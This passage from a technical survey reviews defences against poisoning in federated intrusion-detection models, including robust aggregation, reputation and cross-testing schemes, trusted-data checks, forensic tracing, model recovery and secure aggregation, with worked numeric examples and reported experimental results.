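| Sites that have met the family | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean, two values dropped at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The trimmed mean discards the values from the first two victims because it is set to withstand two attackers. Two attackers could send the same +3 to make the detector flag a competitor's harmless program, and the server could not distinguish the two cases by the numbers alone. Protecting the federation against two attackers therefore means losing the information from its first two victims.

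### The error that no rule can avoid

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, formalized this dilemma in a theorem, which the example illustrates. The right answer is 0.43 if the seventh site is honest and zero, the mean of the other six, if it is malicious. The server sees the same updates in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The best compromise is 0.21, which is wrong by 0.21 either way.

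In general, let $G^2$ be a limit on how much honest sites differ, measured as the average squared distance between each site's slope and the slope of their average error $L_H$. For some differences within that limit, every training method ends at a model $\hat\theta$ with

$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \ \ge\ c\,\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. The left side would be zero if training had finished properly. Doubling the attackers' share doubles the unavoidable error, and doubling the distance between honest sites quadruples it. Longer training does not help, since the server faces the same ambiguity in every round.

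*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calculates how close existing rules come to this limit. If a rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, the error remaining after long training is at most $4\kappa G^2$. To match the limit, $\kappa$ must shrink along with the attackers' share. It does for the trimmed mean, but not for Krum, the median or the geometric median. The guarantees for these three rules are hardly better with one attacker among a thousand sites than with one among twenty.

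An honest majority may not be enough. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) consider a fixed limit $G$ on the differences between sites too restrictive, because it excludes even simple regression problems. They instead allow these differences to grow with the gradient, and prove that the tolerable share of attackers then falls below one half.

Karimireddy and colleagues found an exception to the limit when a single model can fit every site's data at once. Honest updates then all shrink towards zero as training ends, so whatever the attackers still send stands out. They expect this condition to hold for large neural networks, which have enough parameters to fit all the data. But it may not hold for security data. A remote-administration tool can be routine at one company and a sign of intrusion at another, and no detector can classify it correctly at both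 unless its input features identify the company.

### Copying an honest site

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues also devised, the attackers all send copies of one honest site's update. Suppose five honest sites send −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The mean and median are both zero. If two attackers copy a site that sent 1, the mean rises to 0.29 and the trimmed mean to 0.67, while the median and Krum both return 1.

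Every value in this attack comes from an honest site's update. A server could notice exact duplicates, but a little random variation would disguise them. The attackers need to see an honest update before they can copy it. If they can't intercept one, they can train honestly at one compromised site and have the others copy the result. In a security federation, they might copy a site whose data has never included their malware, which would give extra weight to updates trained without it.

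### Mixing updates before combining them

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing as a remedy. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups (buckets), averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Buckets of two halve the variance between honest values, but one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket's average, so the attackers' share of the rule's inputs may double.

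They tested this on handwritten digits with 25 sites, five of which carried out the mimic attack. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting classifier.

| Rule | Similar data at all sites | Different data | Different data, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
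| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The mimic attack barely affects the plain mean, since five copies among 25 updates only shift some weight to one site. When no site is typical, the attack does much more harm to rules that depend on finding a typical one.

Robust aggregation rules such as the median can also fail without any attacker, as the same researchers had already found with identical data at all sites. In a test with 20 honest sites that had different data and very uneven numbers of each digit, the median reached 80.4% accuracy, against 98.8% for the mean. Averaging the sites' updates in pairs before taking the median raised its accuracy to 95.6%. Larger batches of examples solve the problem when all sites have identical data, but not when their data differ, because more examples from one network do not make it resemble another.

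Bucketing depends on chance, and an unlucky shuffle can spread the attackers over many buckets. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues therefore proposed nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update $x_i$ with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting $x_i$ itself, and then applies a robust rule:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j}$$

Here $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $x_i$. If the rule alone has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. With two attackers among 100 sites, a coefficient of 4 would fall to at most about 0.8. With two among seven, the bound is $3.2(\kappa+1)$, which is larger than $\kappa$, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement for a federation this small.

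The experiments are more encouraging. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues trained digit classifiers at 17 sites, four of them malicious, with extremely different data across sites. They ran five attacks, including A Little Is Enough and the mimic attack. The next table gives accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
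| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing clearly helps, but even the best combination was 19 points below the 98.0% accuracy the classifier reached without attackers. The figures are also the highest accuracy reached during each run, so an operator who does not know when to stop training might get lower accuracy.

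Neither method preserves the signal when only one site has met the family. Grouping the seven sites in pairs gives four buckets, three of which still average zero, so the median is zero. With nearest-neighbour mixing set for two attackers, the six unaffected sites stay at zero and the affected site's +3 shrinks to 0.6, so the median is again zero. Mixing lifts the median, from 0 to 0.6, only when three sites have met the family. It can therefore preserve knowledge that several sites share, but a single honest site with an unusual update still can't be told from a single malicious one.

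### Filters and their assumptions

Some defences try to identify malicious sites and remove them or reduce their weight. This requires an assumption about how malicious sites differ from honest ones, and different defences are based on opposite assumptions.

Auror (2016) assumes that honest sites resemble one another. It sorts the values of selected parameters into two clusters and flags sites that repeatedly fall in the smaller one as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues class it as basic outlier detection. FoolsGold, a defence against Sybils, assumes the opposite. Sybils share a goal, so their updates should look alike over time, while updates from honest sites with their own data should differ. FoolsGold therefore reduces the weight of sites whose past updates point in nearly the same direction.

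DeepSight and FLAME, both from 2022, combine clustering with other measures. DeepSight inspects each model's output layer for signs that the training data were unusually narrow, as they often are when someone trains a model mainly on a backdoor. It clusters similar models and rejects clusters in which most members look suspicious. FLAME caps the size of updates and adds noise, but it also clusters updates by direction and keeps only the cluster that contains a majority of them.

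Each of these assumptions is reasonable somewhere, and for each one there is a plausible security federation in which it fails.

| Filter | Assumption | Federation in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Auror | Honest sites are alike and attackers differ | Ten offices and two factories, where the factories form the smaller cluster |
| FoolsGold | Attackers are alike and honest sites differ | Branches of one bank with the same equipment, which look like Sybils |
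| DeepSight | Poisoned models come from narrow data | Members running decoy systems that record only a few kinds of attack |
| FLAME | Most honest updates point in a similar direction | Equal numbers of offices, factories and hospitals, with no majority |

Thein and colleagues built a filter for smart-device traffic whose logic resembles FoolsGold's. Existing robust rules had protected their detector less well as the sites' data became more different. Their filter first averages all the models, and is based on the assumption that a successful attack has pulled this average towards the attackers. Sites far from the average therefore count as honest, and the server uses them as a reference for judging the rest. This helps a first victim, because the filter trusts outliers. But if there are no attackers, or their attack has failed, the sites nearest the average are the most typical honest ones.

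Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that a clustering filter which always forms two groups and discards one will discard honest updates in rounds without an attack. Methods that find the number of clusters themselves may split honest sites into several groups, and the server then has no sure way to determine which group to trust.

### RADAR: letting sites judge one another's models

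RADAR, which Lavaur, Lechevalier and colleagues presented in 2024, makes no assumption about whether honest sites are alike. Two models with very different parameters can both work well, so RADAR compares how they perform. The server lacks a representative test set, so the sites run the tests. Busnel, Lavaur and colleagues, in *Apprentissage fédéré cherche modèles de qualité, bonne réputation exigée*, describe a round as follows:

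1. The sites train as usual, and the server sends every site's model to all the others.
2. Each site tests the models on its own data and returns a score for each.
3. The server groups sites that gave similar scores. It starts with every site on its own and keeps merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are too far apart.
4. Within each group, the server weights the models by reputation and averages them into a model for that group alone.

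The grouping relies on the idea that sites with similar traffic will find the same models useful. Lavaur, Busnel and colleagues tested this in *Metrics and Strategies for Adversarial Mitigation in Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection* with ten sites that drew on four datasets. The scores were enough to group sites that shared a dataset, although the quality of the grouping fluctuated from round to round.

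A site's reputation depends on the scores its models receive. Scores from a member who disagrees with the rest of the group count for less, which makes it harder for colluders to inflate one another's reputations. Old scores fade exponentially, so a site can recover from a bad period. A poor model therefore ends up either in a group of its own, where it harms nobody else, or in an honest group, where it has little weight.

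Busnel and colleagues tested RADAR on four collections of network traffic: CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Bot-IoT, ToN_IoT and UNSW-NB15. All four describe traffic with the same features, and each represented a different kind of organisation. The attackers falsified labels, either for one class (a targeted attack) or across all classes. They acted alone, as a colluding minority of the sites with the same dataset, or as a majority of those sites.

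The table shows the targeted attack's success rate, which is the share of the affected class that the detector missed. "Ideal groups" means plain averaging among sites that share a dataset, as if the server knew which sites those were.

| Attackers | RADAR | FoolsGold | Plain averaging, all sites | Plain averaging, ideal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| One | 0.0% | 93.8% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
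| Colluding minority | 0.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 53.4% |
| Colluding majority | 73.4% | 8.1% | 17.7% | 59.4% |

FoolsGold assumes that sites with similar updates are colluding, and it performs badly when that assumption is wrong. With no attackers, its average accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 79.5% for plain averaging, because it penalised honest sites for being similar. A single attacker gained influence because it resembled no other site. But against a colluding majority, the situation it was designed for, FoolsGold did best.

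Grouping sites greatly improves accuracy but also helps attackers. Without an attack, plain averaging was 79.5% accurate across all sites and 99.2% accurate within ideal groups, so the differences between networks alone lowered accuracy by almost 20 points. But each attacker has a larger share of a small group, and the same colluding minority succeeded 10% of the time against the whole federation and 53% of the time within its group. RADAR's reputation weights removed that advantage as long as honest sites outnumbered the attackers in the group. Otherwise, the weights favoured the attackers, and RADAR did worse than plain averaging.

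An intruder therefore needs a majority only within one group, not across the whole federation. In one group that Busnel and colleagues plot, two attackers faced three honest sites, so compromising one of those three would have given the attackers a majority. Attacks across all classes were much less dangerous because they made the attackers' models so different that RADAR put them in a separate group. The error rate stayed at or below 0.1% even when attackers were in the majority.

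The reputation weights also adjusted when sites changed their behaviour. Sites that began falsifying labels partway through training lost weight quickly, while those that stopped in the third round regained it gradually.

The clean separation may partly reflect the data. Sites either shared a dataset or used entirely separate ones, whereas real networks overlap to varying degrees. The scenarios also omit the case where one site is the first to see a new attack family. That site's model should still score well on the other sites' ordinary traffic, so RADAR, unlike the median, should not discard it. However, the site's own test data would now contain a family that every other model misses. Scores on that data might differ enough to put the site in a separate group, and sites outside that group would not learn from its model.

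Cross-testing also takes a lot of computation. It needs about 400 tests per round with 20 sites and 100 million with 10,000 devices, so Busnel and colleagues recommend it for organisations. It also gives every member the others' models, which the mimic attack and several attacks from the previous section require. Busnel and colleagues suggest protected hardware or added noise to keep private data from leaking. Protected hardware could also hide the models from attackers, if the sites' operators could not access what runs inside it.

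### Recent defences under skewed data

Newer work tests uneven data and attacks together. *FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) used two collections of smart-device traffic, CIC-IoT2023 and ToN-IoT, and gave each site a different mix of traffic classes. Up to 40% of the sites flipped labels, planted backdoors or sent random noise. The server calculates the geometric median of the updates, measures how closely each update's direction agrees with it, and discards updates outside the main cluster. It then gives each remaining site $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{\beta s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the site's agreement with a new geometric median and $\beta$ sets how strongly that agreement affects the weight.

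FedSecure detected over 90% of attacks when 30% of sites were malicious and the data was very uneven across sites. With 40% malicious sites and the most uneven division of data, its F1 score was 0.70, against 0.43 for Krum and 0.35 for FedProx, a training method for uneven data that has no defence against poisoning. This is a substantial gain, but the alternatives were weak and a detector with that score still makes many errors.

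The method achieves this partly by favouring typical sites. If $\beta$ were 2, a site whose update was unrelated to the consensus ($s_j = 0$) would get about a seventh of the weight of a site in full agreement, unless the first filter had already removed it. If that site were the only one with data on a rare family, the loss of its contribution would barely change the overall F1 score.

EnCAgg is designed to keep more of the unusual honest sites. The server must already know that at least two sites are honest. It reduces all updates to the two directions in which they vary most, then uses the distances between the known honest sites' updates to set how close two updates must be to join the same cluster. After a first round of clustering, a small neural network generates artificial updates along the edge of the honest cluster. A second round then brings in any scattered honest update that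 lies near enough to the artificial ones, which the server afterwards discards.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that EnCAgg outperformed the methods they compared it with, whether the share of malicious sites was low or high, including when attackers behaved honestly in some rounds. They tested it on images and news recommendations, so its value for intrusion detection is unknown. EnCAgg also relies on malicious updates being further from honest updates than honest updates are from each other. Careful attackers and diverse networks undermine this condition.

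*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) gives each site an adjustable reputation instead of classifying it as honest or malicious. With 100 sites and image data, this improved robustness by up to 16%. A graded penalty harms an unusual honest site less than exclusion would, but it still reduces how much the shared model gains from what that site has learned.

In the seven-site example, FedSecure and EnCAgg would both probably discard the +3 because it lies far from six identical updates. The affected site could resolve the doubt by giving the other members a sample of the new malware to examine. This works only if the site has isolated a sample and is free to share it, and if the other members check it before the malware reaches them.

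## Can members catch a poisoned model by testing it, and repair it afterwards?

Running the detector on a malware sample can settle a dispute that comparing updates cannot, because anyone can repeat the test and see the verdict. Several defences extend this idea to the whole federation by using data that the defender trusts to evaluate an update or the model it produces. How well this works depends on who holds the data and what the data contain.

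### A trusted dataset at the server

In the method of Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server has a small clean dataset of its own. In each round it trains the global model on these data, as a site would, and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each site's update $\Delta_i$ a trust score:

$$s_i = \max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\Bigr)$$

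The fraction is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The server scales every update to the length of its own and averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_{i} s_i}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose the server's update is (3, 4) and three sites send (4, 3), (0, 50) and (−30, −40). Their scores are 0.96, 0.8 and 0, so the server ignores the third update, shortens the second to (0, 5) and gets a combined update of (2.2, 3.9).

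FLTrust does not need an honest majority, because the server supplies its standard of comparison. In one test, 60% of the sites colluded in an attack designed to defeat FLTrust, and a digit classifier still had an error rate of 4%, the same as under plain averaging without an attack. Fewer than 100 clean examples were enough for results like this. FLTrust did less well against the targeted attacks on photographs in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

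Malware detection makes the choice of clean data harder. Suppose one weight covers common malware and another covers a family missing from the server's data, so the server's update is (1, 0). An honest member that is the first to be attacked by that family sends (0, 1) to raise only the second weight, and scores zero. An attacker who mixes ordinary training with sabotage sends (1, −1), which lowers the second weight, and scores 0.71.

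### Organisations that test the joint model

DTrust, the defence against poisoning in CELEST, spreads the trusted data among the members. Ongun and colleagues reason that an attack one organisation overlooks may stand out on another's data, and that organisations have the resources to run tests. Each member keeps a small trust dataset, which might include traffic to a server that controls malware. Members test only the joint model, not one another's models as in RADAR. A round works as follows:

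1. Each member measures the new global model's loss $L$ (its error) on the trust dataset and compares it with $L_{\min}$, the lowest loss of any earlier global model.
2. If the relative increase, $(L - L_{\min})/L_{\min}$, exceeds a threshold, the member alerts the server. It sends its trust dataset and the number of the round with the best model.
3. The server checks the malicious examples against sources such as VirusTotal. It also confirms that the earlier model does well on the dataset and the new one much worse.
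4. The server recalculates the latest global model without one site's update, tests the result, and repeats this for every site.
5. If the model's loss is higher with a site's update than without it by more than a threshold, the server removes that site and its update. It then contacts the organisation to investigate.

For example, suppose the best earlier loss was 0.20 and the new one is 0.50, an increase of 150%. If removing site 7 lowers the loss to 0.22, but removing any other single site leaves it at about 0.50, the damage came from site 7.

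Ongun and colleagues tested DTrust with web logs from two large university networks, which recorded about 20 million and 9 million requests a day. They split each network into 15 simulated sites and added traffic from real malware. Training ran for 48 half-hour rounds, and the attack began in round 20. Five of the 30 sites labelled one kind of malicious traffic as benign and enlarged their updates. Five other sites, called "helpers", had correctly labelled examples of that traffic.

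The next table gives the joint detector's PR-AUC after one day. PR-AUC combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Traffic the attackers wanted to hide | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, DTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft by the CosmicDuke malware | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Attack on home routers | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
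| Exploit of ThinkPHP, a web framework | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

DTrust detected the poisoning in fewer than four rounds each time. Capping the size of updates was not enough, and the score in the CosmicDuke case still fell to 0.11. The number of helpers also mattered, since one attacker could do about as much damage against one helper as five attackers against five helpers.

Leaving out one site at a time can expose five colluders, even though the remaining four would still do the damage, because the server measures loss instead of counting mistakes. Suppose five of 20 sites push a family's weight from +2 to −10. Without one of them, the weight would be about −8.1. The detector would still miss the family, but its loss on those samples would be 8.1 instead of 10. Including that site raises the loss by about 23%, so a threshold below that would expose each colluder in turn.

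### What the live deployment found

Ongun and colleagues also ran CELEST on both universities' networks. They released a modified version of Mirai among virtual machines they controlled, and only one university labelled the resulting traffic. After ten days of training in June 2021, the joint model scored 0.93 at the other university, where a locally trained model scored zero. The same joint model scored 1.0 when they repeated the exercise in August, and 0.67 in October, when the malware's control server kept changing its address and domain name.

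The researchers then examined the 100 most suspicious log entries at each university on one day. These included 42 web addresses, in 20 domains, that VirusTotal confirmed as malicious. They were not part of the exercise, and the commercial intrusion detector had missed them. Another 24 entries remained unexplained. Even if all of these were false alarms, the detector would have wrongly flagged only about one in 30,000 harmless entries.

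The researchers did not try to poison the model, so the deployment tested the detector but not DTrust. In a real-time trial, the firewall blocked the suspected control server whenever the detector's score exceeded 0.85. A poisoned detector could therefore cause the firewall to block harmless sites or leave an attacker's server reachable.

### Votes among members and tests at the server

BaFFLe, a defence from 2020, also lets members test the joint model, but has them vote on whether to keep it. A group of sites compares the new model's errors in each class with those of recently accepted models, and the server discards the new model if enough sites object. In tests on images, BaFFLe detected every backdoor, with a false alarm rate below 5%. Voting prevents a single liar from blocking training. But if only one member has samples of the targeted family, the others will outvote it. DTrust, by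 contrast, investigates a single alarm if the evidence is sound.

In WeiDetect, the server tests each site's model on its own validation data. It fits a Weibull distribution to the models' F1 scores and keeps a fixed number of sites with the highest cumulative probabilities. That probability always rises with the score, so the server would keep the same sites if it took those with the highest F1 scores.

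Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested WeiDetect with 20 sites, three of them malicious. On the CIC-Darknet2020 dataset, the attackers relabelled half of their samples from one class. The joint model still recognised 73% of that class with WeiDetect, and none of it with Krum, Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the model with WeiDetect recognised more than 91% of the targeted class.

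Neither test covered the most important error, classifying an attack as benign. CIC-Darknet2020 labels traffic by whether it uses Tor or a VPN, and the eight classes taken from the other dataset were all attacks. The validation data also favour easy cases, because the server keeps only examples that a model classifies correctly with more than 90% confidence. A rare family that is hard to classify would probably drop out.

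Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, tried to detect poisoned models without clean data. In their method, SafeFL, the server spends the first 25 or 30 rounds clustering the sites' models and averaging only the largest cluster. It then creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them moves a model along the same path as those early rounds. From then on, it measures the loss of each site's model on these examples, clusters the losses, and keeps the sites in the largest cluster.

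Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image collections, with 30% of the sites malicious. It classified 94 to 100% of sites correctly under six attacks, compared with 70 to 92% for FLTrust. When all sites were honest, FLTrust excluded between 11% and 25% of them and SafeFL at most 2%. A second version of SafeFL rejects every site whose loss is above the median, which should exclude about half the sites when all are honest. Dou and colleagues nevertheless report that it classified 92 to 99% correctly in that case, which is hard to explain.

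SafeFL still relies on an honest majority in the early rounds. Its artificial examples reflect only what the models learned in those rounds, so they are unlikely to represent a family that appears later or at only one site.

### What the tests can miss

No test can reveal errors on a malware family missing from everyone's trusted data. Ongun and colleagues reply that many datasets cover more than one threat, and CELEST also has a procedure for finding new malware. In each round, the global model and a local anomaly detector pick out suspicious log entries for an analyst to label. With no labelled Mirai traffic at the start, reviewing ten entries per round raised the score for Mirai at one university from 0.19 to 0.48. Reviewing 500 raised it to 0.87, but gives the analyst less than four seconds per entry in a half-hour round.

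A member could add the confirmed samples to its trust dataset, but DTrust raises an alarm only when the model gets worse. If the attackers acted before anyone had samples, there may be no better earlier model to compare with.

Even when a trust dataset includes a family, it can have so few examples that a model's failure on that family doesn't noticeably raise the average loss. Testing each family separately would make the failure obvious.

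A malicious member might raise false alarms to waste the server's time or to get an honest competitor removed. DTrust's server therefore asks the accuser for its trust dataset, checks the malicious examples against VirusTotal and repeats the comparison with the earlier model. These checks should stop invented evidence, as far as VirusTotal's verdicts are reliable. They would not stop a member from searching thousands of genuine samples for the few on which an honest site's update did harm. An honest accuser also has to reveal part of its logs, which federated learning is meant to keep private.

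Slow poisoning is harder to trace to an attacker than to notice. Suppose the attackers raise the loss by 2% per round, and the thresholds for raising the alarm and for blaming a site are both 10%. Members compare the model with the best earlier one, so the alarm goes off in the fifth round. But removing an attacker's latest update changes the loss by only about 2%, so the server finds no culprit. Ongun and colleagues suggest leaving out a site's last $k$ updates instead. In this example, leaving out the last five would reveal the full effect. Attackers could still avoid the alarm indefinitely by keeping the total damage just below 10%.

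All of this requires the server to see each site's update. If cryptography hides the updates, the server can return to an earlier model but cannot identify the attacker.

### Tracing the attackers

An investigation may later turn up malware that the joint detector let through. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, use such an input to find the sites responsible. In their method, FLForensics, the server saves the global model and the sites' updates at checkpoints, by default every tenth round. For an input $x$ that the model wrongly labelled $y$, the influence score of site $i$ is

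$$r_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; G_{t-1})^{\top} \Delta_i^t$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of checkpoints at which the site took part, $\alpha_t$ is the server's step size, and $\nabla\ell$ is the slope of the loss for the wrong answer. The score is high if the site's updates made the model more confident in that answer.

An honest site can also score highly if the wrong answer was "benign" and the site holds mostly benign files, because its updates push the model towards calling every file benign. The server therefore calculates a second score, $r'_i$, with a random input in place of $x$. Honest sites of this kind score highly on both, whereas attackers score highly only on the missed malware.

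The server clusters the sites by their two scores and sets aside clusters whose average $r$ is not positive. It flags a remaining cluster as malicious if the cluster's ratio $r'/r$ is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining clusters together. Suppose 20 attackers average 8 for $r$ and 1 for $r'$, while 10 honest sites average 6 for both. The combined ratio is 0.36, the attackers' is 0.125 and the honest sites' is 1, so the server flags only the attackers.

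Under this rule, at least one cluster always has a ratio low enough for an accusation, even if the detector's mistake was accidental. Jia and colleagues therefore propose that the server first compare the two scores in every suspicious cluster and, if they are similar in all of them, treat the mistake as an ordinary one.

FLForensics classified 95 to 100% of sites correctly in tests with three attacks and five image or text datasets, where about 20% of the sites were malicious. FLDetector, which classifies sites by how predictable their updates are, did much worse. Under the A Little Is Enough attack on three image datasets, it labeled every honest site malicious and every attacker honest. This supports the suspicion that attackers who send steady updates can be easier to predict than honest sites.

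Attackers can hide from FLForensics by attacking less often, but this makes the backdoor much less effective. When they attacked with a 20% probability in each round, the method missed 35% of them, and the backdoor worked on 20% of the chosen inputs instead of 68%. Jia and colleagues considered only federations in which at least 10% of sites were malicious, so their results do not cover a federation with one compromised member among 20.

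### Rebuilding the model

The surest way to remove the attackers' past influence is to train a new model without them. Jia and colleagues did this in a case where FLForensics had missed 2 of 20 attackers. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose slightly. But every honest site has to repeat all the training.

To save the sites most of that work, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, let the server estimate updates from its records. The server cannot simply reuse the old updates, because the sites calculated them for a different series of models. In tests, doing so produced models that were little better than guessing. FedRecover therefore corrects each old update:

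$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^t + H_i^t\,(\hat G_{t-1} - G_{t-1})$$

Here $g_i^t$ is the update the site originally sent (in this method, the slope of its loss), $G_{t-1}$ is the old global model and $\hat G_{t-1}$ is the rebuilt one. The matrix $H_i^t$ describes how the site's update changes as the model changes. The server approximates the matrix's effect from rounds in which it has both the old update and a new one.

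To keep errors from building up, the server requests exact updates from the sites in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests them when an estimate contains an implausibly large value. Over 2,000 rounds, the regular requests come to about 222, so each site avoids almost 89% of the work.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 sites had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits, the same results as full retraining. Even if the server had misidentified some sites, FedRecover was generally about as accurate as full retraining, except when the server used plain averaging and at least 40% of the attackers had escaped detection. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data took about 1,000 examples to achieve comparable results, and it worked much less well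 when the examples were unrepresentative.

These experiments used images, purchase records and motion-sensor data, not malware or network traffic. Their storage requirements are easier to apply to security than their other results. FLForensics needed 3 to 22 GB for its checkpoints, while FedRecover, which stores every round, needed up to 200 GB. A detector of CELEST's size has roughly 750,000 parameters, so each update takes about 3 MB. If twenty organisations each sent an update every half hour, storing them all would take 2.9 GB a day, or about 1 TB a year.

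Old training data may be harder to keep than old updates. FedRecover still needs exact updates from the honest sites, so an organisation that has deleted the relevant logs could not fully take part. Keeping the old updates is also risky. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who breaks into the server after training could use them to learn about the members' data.

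## Can a server screen updates it is not allowed to see?

Most of the defences so far require the server to read each site's update. Although an update contains no logs, it reveals something about them. Reading it can therefore defeat the purpose of a federation, because organisations join on the understanding that their telemetry stays private.

Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) measured this leak in *PVBRF-ID*. They trained a joint intrusion detector at ten simulated sites and tried to infer each site's mix of traffic from its update. The inferred mix correlated with the real one at 0.81. The class most over-represented at a site was among the top three guesses 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A server could therefore learn which attacks each member is suffering.

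### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. In its usual form, each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. In this example, A and B share the mask 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 70.

| Site | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +50 +20 | 72 |
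| B | 3 | −50 +70 | 23 |
| C | 4 | −20 −70 | −86 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Real masks are random numbers from a huge range, so a masked value reveals nothing about the update. If a site drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so the sites exchange pieces of their secrets beforehand that the server can use to reconstruct the missing masks.

Suppose C is malicious and its update is −50. The server receives −140 from C, and the sum falls to −45. The server may detect that the sum is wrong, but without C's masks it can't tell that −140 is more suspicious than −86. C could also use masks that differ from the agreed ones, which would make the sum meaningless.

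*Towards Bidirectional Protection in Federated Learning* (2020) proposes running secure aggregation within separate groups of sites and comparing the group sums. As with bucketing, a few attackers can spoil a larger share of the sums than their share of the membership. If 20 organisations form five groups, two attackers in different groups make up 10% of the members but can spoil 40% of the sums. Larger groups hide each member better but leave fewer sums to compare.

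### Proving that an update is small

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) keeps a single server and requires each site to prove that its update is within a size limit. The site sends a commitment to each parameter, which fixes the value without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof that the values obey the limit, which reveals nothing else. The server discards any update whose proof fails.

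The server can set the limit by asking every site for the size of its update and taking 1.5 times the median. The sites don't need to prove these reports, because the median is robust to a minority of false ones. The updates stay private even if the server breaks the protocol, but the screening works only if the server follows it.

RoFL stops and misses the same attacks as norm clipping. In tests on images, a norm limit blocked attackers who took part in a single round, but not a persistent attacker with a backdoor for rare inputs. With one malicious site among the 30 or 40 in each round, such a backdoor reached 50% accuracy after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photographs. Lycklama and colleagues consider a persistent attacker unlikely when a server selects from hundreds of thousands of devices, but in a federation of 20 organisations, a compromised member takes part in every round.

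The proofs require a lot of computation and upload data. For 262,000 parameters, they took a site 157 seconds on a powerful machine and 514 on a weak one, and increased its upload 72-fold to 75 MB. If the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can instead check a random sample of parameters, which it chooses after the site has committed to all the values. This cut the site's time from 154 seconds to 9.

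Checking a sample of an update's parameters is safe only if a malicious update breaks the limit in many of them. Lycklama and colleagues assume it does so in at least 0.5% of the parameters. To keep the chance of missing the violation to one in 100 million, the server must then check about 1.4% of the parameters. They expect that an attack on fewer parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated. That may not hold for malware detectors, because a few weights can belong to features found in only one malware family. If an update broke the limit in ten parameters, a 1.4% sample would miss all ten about 87% of the time.

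### Splitting updates between two servers

Two servers run by separate organisations can avoid most of this overhead. A site whose value is 5 might send 12 to one server and −7 to the other. Neither server can work out the 5 from its own number. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all sites, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the updates.

Prio, a system for collecting private statistics, splits data in this way and checks that each submission is well formed. *ELSA*, by Rathee, Shen and colleagues, presents a faster version for federated learning. The servers jointly calculate each update's size from the split values and reject any update above a limit. The sites supply the random numbers for this calculation, and the servers verify them.

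The updates stay private as long as one of the two servers is honest, even if the other colludes with malicious sites. But either server can falsify the size checks or the final sum, so both must follow the protocol for the model to be sound. A cheating server might also exclude all sites but one, so that the "sum" reveals that site's update. To prevent this, the honest server refuses to release a total from too few sites.

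ELSA checks each update separately, so it cannot run the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, which compare updates with one another. *ScionFL* (2022) reports that its size check is not robust enough against the Min-Max attack.

Finding two independent operators may be harder than running the protocol. Rathee and colleagues point to working examples such as Firefox's telemetry, but companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit. *Dual Defense* (2025) avoids the second server by using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data.

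### Comparing directions in secret

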